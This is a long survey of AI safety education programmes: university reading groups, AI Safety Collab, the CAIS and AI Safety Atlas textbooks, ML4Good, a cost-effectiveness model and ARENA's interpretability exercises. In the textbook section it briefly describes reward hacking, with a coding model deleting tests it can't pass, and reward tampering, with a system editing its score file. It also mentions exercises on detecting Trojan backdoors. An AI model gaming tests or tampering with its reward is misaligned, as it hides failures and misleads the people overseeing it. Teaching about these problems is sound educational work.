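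Fast growth makes it harder to find facilitators who know much more than their group. Harvard and MIT avoided this problem in 2022 because they had many researchers nearby. All but one of their facilitators had done research on the subject they taught, and most were doctoral students. The organisers believed this improved the discussions and made the course more credible. Few city groups could copy them, and the organiser at USC wrote that no one there had comparable research experience.

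Groups without experts can at least make sure that facilitators know the readings. *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days* reports that the organisers' most important lesson was probably to be familiar with the curriculum. They could have used the time better if they had known the texts and the purpose of each week. Groups can also pair facilitators, as MAIA does, so that a new facilitator can work beside someone who has taught the course before.

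### Research on peer-led teaching

Education researchers have studied peer teaching for decades, mostly in ordinary university courses. *The Impact of Peer Tutoring Programs on Students' Academic Performance* combined 27 experiments and quasi-experiments in higher education and found an average effect of g = 0.48, where g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, this effect puts the average tutored student ahead of about 68 per cent of untutored students. Individual tutoring had a significantly larger effect, which is a reason to expect a smaller one from groups of eight.

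Zha, Estes and Xu (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the effect of duration, task, and training*, also found a moderate benefit when students led the learning. The benefit varied significantly with the kind of task, and problem-based tasks worked best. It did not vary significantly with the length of the programme or with whether the student leaders had training. The finding on training is mildly reassuring for groups with inexperienced facilitators, but a comparison across a limited number of studies can easily miss a real effect.

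*Effectiveness of Peer-assisted learning in medical education* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2025) compared peer-assisted learning with traditional teaching across 81 randomised trials. Students did better on both theory and practical skills with peer-assisted learning, though the advantage might be small in fields that require highly specialised knowledge.

These results apply only partly to voluntary AI safety groups. Degree students generally have exams to pass, and their answers can be marked against established knowledge. A voluntary safety group has no exam, loses about half its members, and spends much of its time on questions that researchers still dispute. The studies support the claim that a student can explain gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, well enough to another student, but they are much weaker evidence that a student can judge whether an argument about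 AGI is sound.

The finding on tasks is more useful because most of these courses consist of reading and talking. The USC organiser mixed Ngo's readings with material from a more technical course and thought members liked the coding assignments best. The organisers in Germany also recommended compulsory exercises and final quizzes, after fewer than five people submitted a project in one round and two in the next.

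### How AI Safety Collab pools local groups

AI Safety Collab, run by the European network ENAIS, lets local groups share the work of running a course. A student in a town with no experienced facilitators can recruit participants and leave most of the administration to the network. The table combines the duties AI Safety Collab set out for local organisers in spring 2025 with the arrangements for winter 2026.

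| The local organiser | The network |
|---|---|
| Advertises the course in the area | Supplies advertising templates |
| Finds facilitators where possible | Trains facilitators and finds others if a group has too few |
| Holds in-person meetups, if wanted | Handles applications, timetables and online tools |
| Talks individually with keen participants afterwards | Answers questions on Slack |

*AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) estimated that an organiser would spend two to ten hours a week on recruitment, and at most three once the course had begun. The course had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten, using the AI Safety Atlas. Earlier rounds had lasted eight weeks.

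Pooling makes facilitators easier to share, but someone still has to volunteer. When a reader asked whether facilitators would be paid for the winter 2026 round, ENAIS said it didn't have the money. According to *Better Futures Fellowship*, the programme has had 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators across 11 rounds of its AI safety courses. That is about six participants per trained facilitator, close to the ratio in the 48-person example.

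Completion rates depend heavily on who is counted. In 2025 AI Safety Collab advertised that 63 per cent of participants in earlier rounds had finished, and by December it put the figure for recent rounds at 54 per cent. It didn't publish how it calculated either figure. In the German figures for summer 2024, 38 people finished, which is 63 per cent of the 60 who came to at least one session but 46 per cent of the 82 who were accepted. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants never came, although the organisers had admitted nearly everyone.

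The German organisers also asked whether participants would have got involved in AI safety without the course. About half said no in the winter round and about a quarter in the summer round. These answers are guesses, and only 18 and 8 people returned the two surveys. The organisers themselves called the results indicative. Their estimate of the time they and the facilitators spent, nine to ten hours for each person who finished, is more reliable.

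AI Safety Collab's current round is a different kind of course, about how to make the future good if humanity survives. In *Applications Open*, AI Safety Collab gives the dates as 31 August to 1 November 2026 and asks for relevant background. Participants spend five weeks on discussion and four on a project. Lili, Kambar and Dennis (2026), in *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, want participants to identify where they disagree with the arguments "rather than deferring to them", and the weekly exercises include writing objections. Introductory courses could add this exercise to make participants less likely to form the same opinions from the same readings.

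### Groups in Asia, Latin America and Africa

The AI Safety Atlas lets a small group start a course without writing a syllabus. AI Safety UAE's Literacy Working Group advertised a free eight-week course based on the Atlas, held in person in Dubai for at most ten people. BAISH, a group in Buenos Aires, hosted the Project Sprint that BlueDot Impact funded there to reach new talent.

Elsewhere, people mostly appear as individual participants. Of the 234 people whose locations AI Safety Collab recorded in 2025, 32 were in London, 9 in Bengaluru, 3 in Abuja and 2 in Kigali. The published list covers only selected cities, so it may omit others. Three people in Abuja are too few for a local discussion group, and online groups probably let them take part.

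### Who keeps the groups going

Student organisers graduate, and the best ones work long hours before they do. In autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups had more than a dozen organisers who each gave over ten hours a week. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to found groups, reported in 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had a group. It blamed the time required and students' fear of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus.

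The initiative's list of priority universities includes USC, where students started a group in 2022. That suggests the group has closed or become inactive, although the initiative doesn't explain why it listed USC.

Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024, runs the Pathfinder fellowship for student organisers to make their groups less fragile. The fellowship offers money for expenses "from compute to speaker events to pizza", stipends for graduate students, and advice from experienced organisers (*Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*). In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced that Kairos was taking over funding student groups from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy wanted to pass on its small grant programmes and thought Kairos had a strong team and record.

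In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes. By then Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos now wants to pay regional organisers to look after several groups each. These organisers wouldn't have to leave when a class graduates, which would help with turnover. MAIA's parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, already gives it similar protection against turnover.

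This support makes groups depend less on particular students and more on a single donor. Coefficient Giving funds both MAIA and Kairos, and Kairos funds the Seeding Initiative. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, many groups could lose money at once.

The donor also used to fund university effective altruism groups, and recruitment has ties to the movement. An effective altruism website listed *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, an introductory AI safety course, under "Building effective altruism", among other headings. The current AI Safety Collab course is aimed primarily at people who already know effective altruist principles. Students who dislike the movement may stay away, and those who join may hear a narrow range of views about which problems deserve attention.

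In 2022, organisers at Harvard and MIT tried to widen alignment's appeal by advertising it mainly as an interesting technical problem, through computer science and mathematics classes, and they thought this worked well. The German organisers recommended recruiting beyond effective altruist networks, in fields such as computer science and political science. Neither group published figures on how many of its participants came from outside effective altruism.

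## Two free textbooks and the courses built on them

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and CeSIA, in Paris, have written their own textbooks and put them online for free. The student groups at MIT, Brown and Irvine instead teach from lists of articles by many authors.

### From lectures to a textbook at the Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, began with recorded lectures on machine learning (ML) safety. His course, Introduction to ML Safety, is for people who already understand deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He made the lectures, readings and assignments public so that anyone could study them on their own.

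In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety also began an eight-week online round with teaching assistants, and promised $500 to participants who finished. Participants needed at least five hours a week: about an hour for lectures, one to two hours for reading, one to two for written assignments and an hour for discussion. For the summer round, the center allowed up to ten hours a week and asked for a "solid background in deep learning", where before it had asked only for familiarity. It advised people without that background to take the first six weeks of an MIT course and then 13 lectures from the University of Michigan, which could take a beginner longer than the safety course.

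The course opens with hazard analysis, the methods engineers use to anticipate accidents. It continues with robustness (keeping models safe in unusual situations and under attack), monitoring (spotting misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning for cyberdefence. The programming assignments include one on detecting Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a particular input. Hendrycks leaves existential risk until the end, whereas Ngo's course and MAIA's begin with the case for worrying about AGI. His order should suit machine-learning researchers who want reliable models but doubt that AI could threaten humanity.

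Hendrycks wrote his later textbook, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, for a wider audience. According to the book, readers need no technical knowledge, and the chapter on how AI works contains no mathematics. Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the core of the earlier course, are sections in one of the book's eight chapters. The others cover subjects such as safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, game theory and governance. A reader can learn why AI companies might race one another even if all of them would be safer going slowly, but won't learn to train or test a model. The earlier lectures are therefore a better start for someone who wants to run experiments. The book suits people in policy or management, and engineers who know little about institutions.

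The Center for AI Safety also runs a free online course on the book. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* describes nine weeks of group discussion, starting with an ice-breaker, and four weeks on a personal project. In each discussion week, participants read for two to three hours and join a two-hour video call. That is around 40 hours before the project starts, more than BlueDot's entire technical course. Participants earn a certificate if they attend the discussions and submit a project.

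The projects range widely. *Featured Projects* lists among the best of 2025 Marshall Jiang's "Gauss-Newton Under Adversarial Attacks" and Alexander Golubski's "Trained in China 2030", on whether China will centralise its computing power. At least some participants evidently arrive with technical skills that the course doesn't teach.

It is doubtful whether either course is still running in 2026. The last known round of Introduction to ML Safety ended in August 2023. The newest featured projects from the textbook course date from summer 2025. Its website still invites people to join, but the course page gives dates from 2024. The book was still free to read and download in July 2026.

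### The AI Safety Atlas

CeSIA adapted its textbook from an AI safety course that its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, taught at two of the French *écoles normales supérieures* (ENS), which are highly selective universities. The main author is Markov Grey, who used to write scripts for videos about AI safety. Jeanne Salle, who teaches the subject at ENS Ulm in Paris, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, also contributed.

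*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) has nine chapters. The first four cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies for reducing those risks, and governance. The other five are more technical and cover evaluations, specification, generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. The chapters on specification and generalisation cover the problems that MAIA teaches as outer and inner alignment.

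By 2025 the Atlas had more than 600 pages and one full-time staff member. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a funding proposal, describes how the team revises the text using feedback from readers, who rate each chapter and say which sections need work. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7, and the team's target for understanding was 4.5. These ratings can identify confusing chapters, but readers may still give a clear chapter a 5 when they have misunderstood it.

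The team estimated that a proper update takes at least 20 hours per section. With three to five sections in each of nine chapters, revising the whole book would take 540 to 900 hours, roughly a third to a half of one person's working year. To keep up, the team began using AI tools to search hundreds of papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts. By the time it wrote the proposal, it had used them for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. This saves search time, but the team still has to check that each source supports the text.

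CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS* is an open-source book, but its home page doesn't name a licence, so anyone who plans to publish an adapted version should ask first. Translations were still only planned in 2025. The team had volunteers for French, German and Portuguese, but the version it wanted most, a professional Mandarin translation, depended on raising €134,000 for the year's work. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last updated in July 2026, lists English as the only language.

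### How the two books teach interpretability

Hendrycks introduces interpretability in his chapter on making single AI systems safer. One illustration shows a "feature visualization", an artificial image that strongly activates a particular neuron in a network, beside ordinary pictures that activate the same neuron. If both sides were full of dogs' noses, for example, a reader could guess what the neuron detects without knowing how the artificial image was made. Hendrycks treats the subject briefly, and the Atlas team complained that he fits interpretability, monitoring and evaluations into a single subsection. His table of contents is consistent with this.

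Grey and colleagues give interpretability a chapter, which starts with methods that only observe a model. These include feature visualisation and probes like the ones Wiryadi tested on Indonesian conversations. The chapter then covers methods that change the model's behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher copies some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In steering, the researcher alters these numbers to push the model towards a chosen behaviour.

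The order matters because observation alone can mislead. A neuron might be active whenever a picture contains a dog but have no influence on the model's answer. Patching can test for that influence. The chapter ends with attempts to automate the search for the parts of a network that matter.

Hendrycks's illustration is enough to show a policy analyst what interpretability is. A student deciding whether to specialise in it also needs to understand the difference between observing a model and intervening on it, and to try both. Hendrycks's earlier lecture course offers some of that practice in an assignment where students use transparency tools to find inconsistencies in language models trained on ethical judgements.

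### What a textbook adds to a list of links

A textbook author can define a term once and keep using it in the same sense. The Atlas team argues that a textbook is worth writing because an author only has to explain an idea once, while every reader of a poor explanation has to spend time working it out. If 400 students read a section that took 20 hours to revise, the revision makes up for that time by saving each student just three minutes.

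The chapters can also build on one another. Grey and colleagues introduce specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, in the chapter on risks. They then separate two forms of it in the specification chapter. In reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward, as when a coding model deletes the tests it can't pass. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the reward itself, for instance by editing the file that records its score. They next explain methods that might help, such as training on human feedback, and use the limits of those methods to introduce the chapters on generalisation and oversight. Readers had told the Atlas team that such connections helped them most, and that the early chapters had too few.

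Exercises also benefit, because a teacher who knows what students have read can set questions that depend on it. Camille Berger, who helped lead the ENS course while the Atlas was in development, wrote on Manifund that its facilitation guide "did most of the heavy-lifting".

The drawback is that students learn one author's way of dividing up the subject. The Center for AI Safety sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs, while Grey and colleagues sort them into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. A student who reads only one book could easily mistake its categories for the standard ones. Definitions of basic terms also differ. In his lecture course, Hendrycks defines alignment as reducing "inherent model hazards" and includes machine ethics, a broader definition than getting a system to do what its developers or users intend.

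An author's mistakes and omissions also reach every course that uses the book. In another comment on Manifund, Alejandro Acelas praised a talk based on the Atlas's risks chapter but objected to how it summarised two biology studies. In one, chatbots gave students instructions for obtaining a dangerous pathogen, but the speaker left out that the instructions contained critical failures and would not have worked. Acelas was happy for a bootcamp to use the talk, but didn't want it to be participants' only view of the future of AI. A reading list with several authors gives students a better chance of noticing an omission like this.

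Textbooks also go out of date faster than reading lists. MAIA can change a week's topic between rounds by replacing a few links, whereas the Atlas team has to rewrite a section and its connections to other chapters. The team listed this as a major risk to the project. Hendrycks reduced the problem by focusing on ideas from older fields, such as safety engineering and game theory, which change slowly. But teachers can't publish an updated edition of his book, because its licence forbids adaptations.

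A course can combine the two formats by using a textbook for concepts that change slowly and adding a few recent papers by other authors each week.

### Courses in Paris and Vancouver

The French course, which Segerie calls the Turing Seminar, is part of the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* describes seven two-hour classes and a project. About 100 students a year take the ENS courses, which are accredited.

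A student group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver used the Atlas for a seven-week reading group with 30 to 50 students per round, and chose it again for another round. Josh Thorsteinson, one of the organisers, called it "the best and most up-to-date resource I know". Grey and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements, so he may not be entirely impartial.

About three quarters of the students counted in the Atlas team's 2025 proposal were in programmes connected to Segerie, one of the book's authors, who founded ML4Good and led the Turing Seminar. About 250 came from ML4Good bootcamps and 100 from the ENS courses, compared with roughly 80 from AI Safety Collab and 30 to 50 from Vancouver. These figures only partly support the team's description of its growth as "largely organic", meaning that course organisers found the book and chose it on its merits.

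Outside use then grew. CeSIA's *Impact* reports more than 300 AI Safety Collab students in the second quarter of 2025, which would bring the share from Segerie's programmes down to about half. CeSIA also claims 7,300 independent readers a year, but this is a projection from website traffic and doesn't show how many people finish a chapter or the whole book.

### The ML4Good bootcamps

ML4Good runs AI safety bootcamps that use the Atlas as core reading. The first took place in France, and others followed in Germany, Switzerland, Britain, Brazil, Canada and Asia. Segerie (2026) describes the programme as funded by the European Commission.

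Each bootcamp takes about 20 people, so 250 students a year would fill 12 or 13 of them. ML4Good (2026) advertised four European bootcamps for September and October:

| Track | Country | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | UK | 2–10 September |
| Governance and strategy | France | 14–22 September |
| Technical | France | 26 September–4 October |
| Governance and strategy | France | 19–27 October |

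The dates for these courses cover nine calendar days, though ML4Good calls them eight-day courses. Teaching is in English. Tuition, accommodation and meals are free, and participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it. Applications closed on 1 July.

The technical track is for people with some technical background who want a job that requires safety expertise. The other, broader track includes people interested in policy, operations, media and running AI safety groups. ML4Good wants applicants who have taken a first step, such as taking a BlueDot course or attending a university group's events, and who are looking for a fellowship, job or ambitious project. A bootcamp is therefore a second course for most participants.

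As evidence of results, ML4Good lists places where alumni have gone, including the UK's AI Security Institute (under its former name), the European Commission, MATS and CeSIA. It gives no numbers, so readers can't tell what share of alumni found such positions. MATS and CeSIA are weaker evidence than some of the other examples, because MATS is itself a training programme and CeSIA grew out of the team that created ML4Good. Like MATS, ML4Good chooses people who were already trying to enter the field.

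### A 2023 estimate of what student programmes are worth

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate the value of this kind of programme. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents the models built for the Center, which measure value in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness research tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

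The modellers convert other work into this unit with weights. An hour from a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour, and an hour from a professor counts as ten. They rate Trojan research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and give some other topics a relevance of zero. For each participant, they calculate:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum, over a career, of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

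They do this once with the programme and once without it. The difference is the programme's counterfactual effect, which they divide by its cost in millions of dollars.

Their simplest example is an imaginary programme that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, starts work in two years and retires 58 years later. With the programme, any who become scientists work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. Without it, they work on something with a relevance of 0. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so ten add 11.6. Dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

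With fuller assumptions, the modellers reached these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
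| Paying a scientist to study Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a PhD student to study Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day rationality programme unrelated to the AI Safety Atlas. The student group is a composite based on groups such as MAIA. MLSS was the Center's own course, and the modellers rated it poorly, mainly because they thought it changed participants' research topics very little. They expected its replacement, Introduction to ML Safety, to be more cost-effective but didn't give a figure for it.

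The relevance weight for a research topic can change the answer more than anything else. In the simple example, someone who considers adversarial robustness ten times as valuable would get 580 QARYs per $1 million, and someone who considers it worthless would get none. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of relevance could give final results a thousandfold apart. One scientist can produce 84 QARYs in a single year because the modellers assume ten times the average ability and a topic with ten times the relevance, which gives 100 before small adjustments for time and productivity.

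The modellers value research 20 per cent less for each year of delay, because early researchers in a fast-growing field can influence its direction. In the simple example, this discount cuts the result from 58 to about 2.9, since most of the students' work is decades away. In the full model, discounting, lower productivity and people leaving AI together reduce the results by factors of about 20 to 70, but the four student programmes stay in the same order. The order can change at extreme discount rates. If research is very urgent, the student group comes first because some of its members are already doctoral students. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models would choose a much lower rate, and the group would then tie for last.

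The remaining inputs are also uncertain. The modellers drew on surveys of practitioners and the Center's staff, and called most of their assumptions "first-pass guesses". They contacted the organisers of the Atlas Fellowship, who were too busy to help. One reader said the model would be easier to use if it showed which inputs came from programme data and which from the Center's own opinions. The Center was also judging two of its own programmes, which it ranked first and third of the four.

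The table is therefore a poor guide to how a donor should divide money in 2026. The method is still useful for finding out why two people disagree. If they agree about costs and careers but value different research topics, more data about participants won't settle the argument.

A later estimate avoids the problem of relevance by counting new researchers. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated with 70 per cent confidence that 5 to 10 per cent of participants, who work on research projects in teams, become safety researchers because of the camp. The result depends on how one counts people who didn't answer the survey. If none of them became researchers because of the camp, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent, compared with the 7.9 per cent that Arb Research considered most reasonable. This roughly fivefold difference is much smaller than the thousandfold range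 in the Center's model, but the estimate doesn't measure the quality of the new researchers' work.

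## ARENA: learning research engineering by writing code

Readers of the AI Safety Atlas can learn what activation patching is, but most would need practice to implement it. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week bootcamp in London, provides that practice. Participants build small versions of the systems that safety researchers study, then repeat well-known experiments on them.

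Callum McDougall founded ARENA. In a report on its second round, held in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall explain that they drew on Jacob Hilton's deep-learning curriculum and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They thought a lack of engineering experience kept many people out of AI safety jobs, and that universities were slow to provide it. Some of their participants said their undergraduate courses hadn't covered transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

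### Five weeks in London

The course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also houses Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several fellowships. The eighth round, ARENA 8.0, ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026.

| Week | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Neural networks | Build and train simple networks in PyTorch, a programming library |
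| 1 | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | Build a small language model and study its internals |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Train systems by reward, first in simple environments and then on language models |
| 3 | Evaluations | Write tests for language models and build AI agents |
| 4 | Capstone project | Carry out a week of research |

In the optional week, participants write their own version of backpropagation, the calculation of how much each number inside a network contributed to its error. Only two of the 27 people who started the eighth round skipped that week.

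In week 1, participants build a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and then choose among exercises on interpretability. One option is to retrace a study of how GPT-2 predicts the right name in a sentence. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna", and participants look for the parts of the network that produce this answer.

The second week covers two standard ways to learn from reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes small updates that raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Participants then use PPO to train a language model. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a 2025 participant warns that the day on learning from human feedback deals mainly with this use of PPO, and that only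 the bonus exercises covered how to learn what people prefer.

In week 3, participants write a multiple-choice test and run it on current models with Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. The material on AI control is optional.

The capstone is the least structured part. In 2023, one project examined why a maze-solving network pursued the wrong goal, and another traced how information moves through a language model. O'Rourke and McDougall report that several participants continued their projects long after the course. The last week also includes career talks and conversations with former participants who work in AI safety.

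### How a day runs

Each day starts with a lecture. Participants then work on the exercises in pairs, for six to seven hours a day according to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. Partners take turns, so neither has to concentrate fully the whole time, and one can often continue when the other is stuck. If both are stuck, they message a teaching assistant on Slack.

At the end of each day, everyone fills in a two-minute form that includes questions about the pair work. ARENA feeds the answers into an algorithm that matches people with partners they work well with. At least two guest speakers visit each week, and many participants said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

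Each set of exercises is a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run. In a typical exercise, the participant reads about one idea, writes a short function that applies it, and runs a test that checks the function's output. Each exercise has a written solution and ratings for difficulty and importance. The 2025 participant advises people to do the important exercises even if they are difficult, and, if they get stuck, to find the one missing piece in the solution and then continue without it.

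### What is free and what only participants get

All the exercises are free online, including the tests and solutions. ARENA moved them to a new website in early 2026. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall describes a planner on the site that gives learners a weekly and daily schedule, and a sidebar where they can ask a language model about an exercise. People who study alone can join a Slack group, which had more than 300 members in 2023. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* also includes the transformer and interpretability exercises in its resources.

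Only participants get the lectures, a partner, in-person teaching assistants and a desk at LISA. ARENA also pays for their travel, visas, accommodation and meals. It doesn't pay a stipend, so people who take unpaid leave lose five weeks' income.

One participant in the eighth round said the course's main benefit was structure and motivation, more than faster learning. This fits the completion figures, since 26 of the 27 people who started the round finished it, while about half dropped out of the part-time student groups at Harvard and MIT. But ARENA's participants had passed a demanding selection process and travelled to London, so the format explains only part of the difference.

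### Finding an induction head

One of the first interpretability exercises is to find an induction head, a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If a news story mentions "Marta Kovacs" and later uses "Marta" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kovacs" as the next word, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of numbers that represents what it has computed there so far. Attention moves information between positions. A transformer has many attention heads, and each moves information according to its own pattern.

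To decide where to take information from, a head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to and including it. Queries and keys are both lists of numbers. Roughly speaking, the query represents what information to look for, and a key represents what information a position contains. The head scores each match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which mathematicians call a dot product. It then converts the scores into weights:

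weight from position i to position j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) for m = 0 to i

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the length of each list. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The sum stops at i because the model can't use later tokens. If one weight is 0.9, most of what the head adds at position i comes from the position with that weight.

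An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer to find the right position. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Kovacs" also contains the information that "Marta" came just before. When "Marta" appears again, the induction head's query matches that information, and the head attends to "Kovacs". The mechanism needs at least two layers, and the ARENA exercise uses a two-layer model.

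Participants test for induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on familiar phrases. An induction head should attend from the second copy of a token to the token just after the first copy, as poppingtonic explains in *Observing and Validating Induction heads in SOLU-8l-old*.

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, with positions numbered from 0, the second A is at position 4. The first A is at position 0 and B follows it at position 1, so from position 4 the head should attend to position 1. The table shows the same step for each token in the second half, with the weights of an imaginary head. The last column is for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions.

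| Position | Token | Should attend to | Weight in the imaginary head | Even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 1 (B) | 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 5 | B | 2 (C) | 0.8 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 6 | C | 3 (D) | 0.7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| 7 | D | 4 (A) | 0.8 | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The imaginary head scores 0.8, five times what evenly spread attention would score, so it is probably an induction head. A longer sequence makes the difference clearer. With 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, evenly spread attention would score only about 0.014.

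To do this for a whole model, participants use TransformerLens, a library by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that gives access to a model's internal numbers. For each head, they get a grid of weights with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to. They write a function that averages the weights along the relevant diagonal, apply it to every head and list the heads with high scores. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* reports spending around eight hours on a similar exercise from Hilton's curriculum, most of it on ARENA's material.

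A head can score highly without being an induction head. One that always attends three positions back would score well on A B C D A B C D, whatever the tokens were. Changing the length of the repeated sequence distinguishes the two, because an induction head follows the match while this head still attends three positions back. The cut-off for counting a head as an induction head is also a matter of judgement. poppingtonic compared the scores that identify induction heads in two models, and left open whether the method gives reproducible results.

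Even a genuine match is only an observation, and *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the exercise, treats attention patterns as clues. To test whether the head affects the prediction, a researcher can set its output to zero while the model runs. If the model then becomes much worse at predicting the second copy, the head was contributing.

### Who gets in

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, compared with about 370 for the seventh. The report's summary lists 30 offers, but a later passage gives 35 people selected, eight of whom couldn't attend. The second figure fits the 27 who started. Either way, 5 or 6 per cent of applicants were offered a place.

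Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an online interview. They need to program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Those who get in receive about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme, and it advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety, such as the 80,000 Hours job board.

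ARENA also considers how likely applicants are to work on safety rather than on AI development in general, since the same skills are useful for both. It does not screen people who use the free exercises. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall worried that good teaching material on any of their subjects could also speed up work on AI capabilities, which was one of their reasons for not adding certain topics to the next round.

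The eighth round was ARENA's most academic so far. Of the 26 people who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, including independent researchers and people who had just finished another programme.

### What participants said they learned

In surveys before the first day and on the last day, ARENA participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table gives the average ratings before and after the two rounds in 2026.

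| Skill | ARENA 7.0 (January–February) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Finding circuits, groups of parts that perform a task together | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
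| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 → 9.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

(ARENA gives the final score for interpretability in the eighth round as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another.)

In the eighth round, participants' confidence in building a PPO agent rose by 4.7 points, while their confidence in reinforcement learning as a whole rose by 3. People who have just built an agent have good reason to think they could do it again, but they may also have realised how much of the subject they haven't seen.

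### Why these ratings can't measure skill

The ratings measure confidence, and people can use the scale differently as they learn. Someone who has read a few blog posts on interpretability might rate themselves a 5. After a week of exercises they have learned a great deal, but they also know what an expert can do, so they might give themselves the same rating. Others may finish the exercises wrongly believing they could do the same work without ready-made tests and nearby assistants.

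ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. In the eighth round, most thought their ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. In the seventh round, the three answers were about equally common. But this check also relies on self-assessment, and participants answered on the last day of a course that had housed and fed them for free, which may have made them generous.

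Even perfectly accurate ratings couldn't show how much of the gain was due to the course, since many participants would probably have spent some of those five weeks learning anyway. The participants in London improved in interpretability from 3.7 to 6.4, a gain of 2.7 points. If a similar group had used the free exercises at home and improved from 3.7 to 5.5, only 0.9 points of the London gain would be the effect of attending. ARENA has no such comparison group, but it asked participants to guess how long they would have needed alone, and their average answer was 9.6 weeks.

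The same problem makes comparing rounds risky. Participants in the seventh round finished with higher scores in every row of the table, but they were different people and also began with higher scores in all but two rows.

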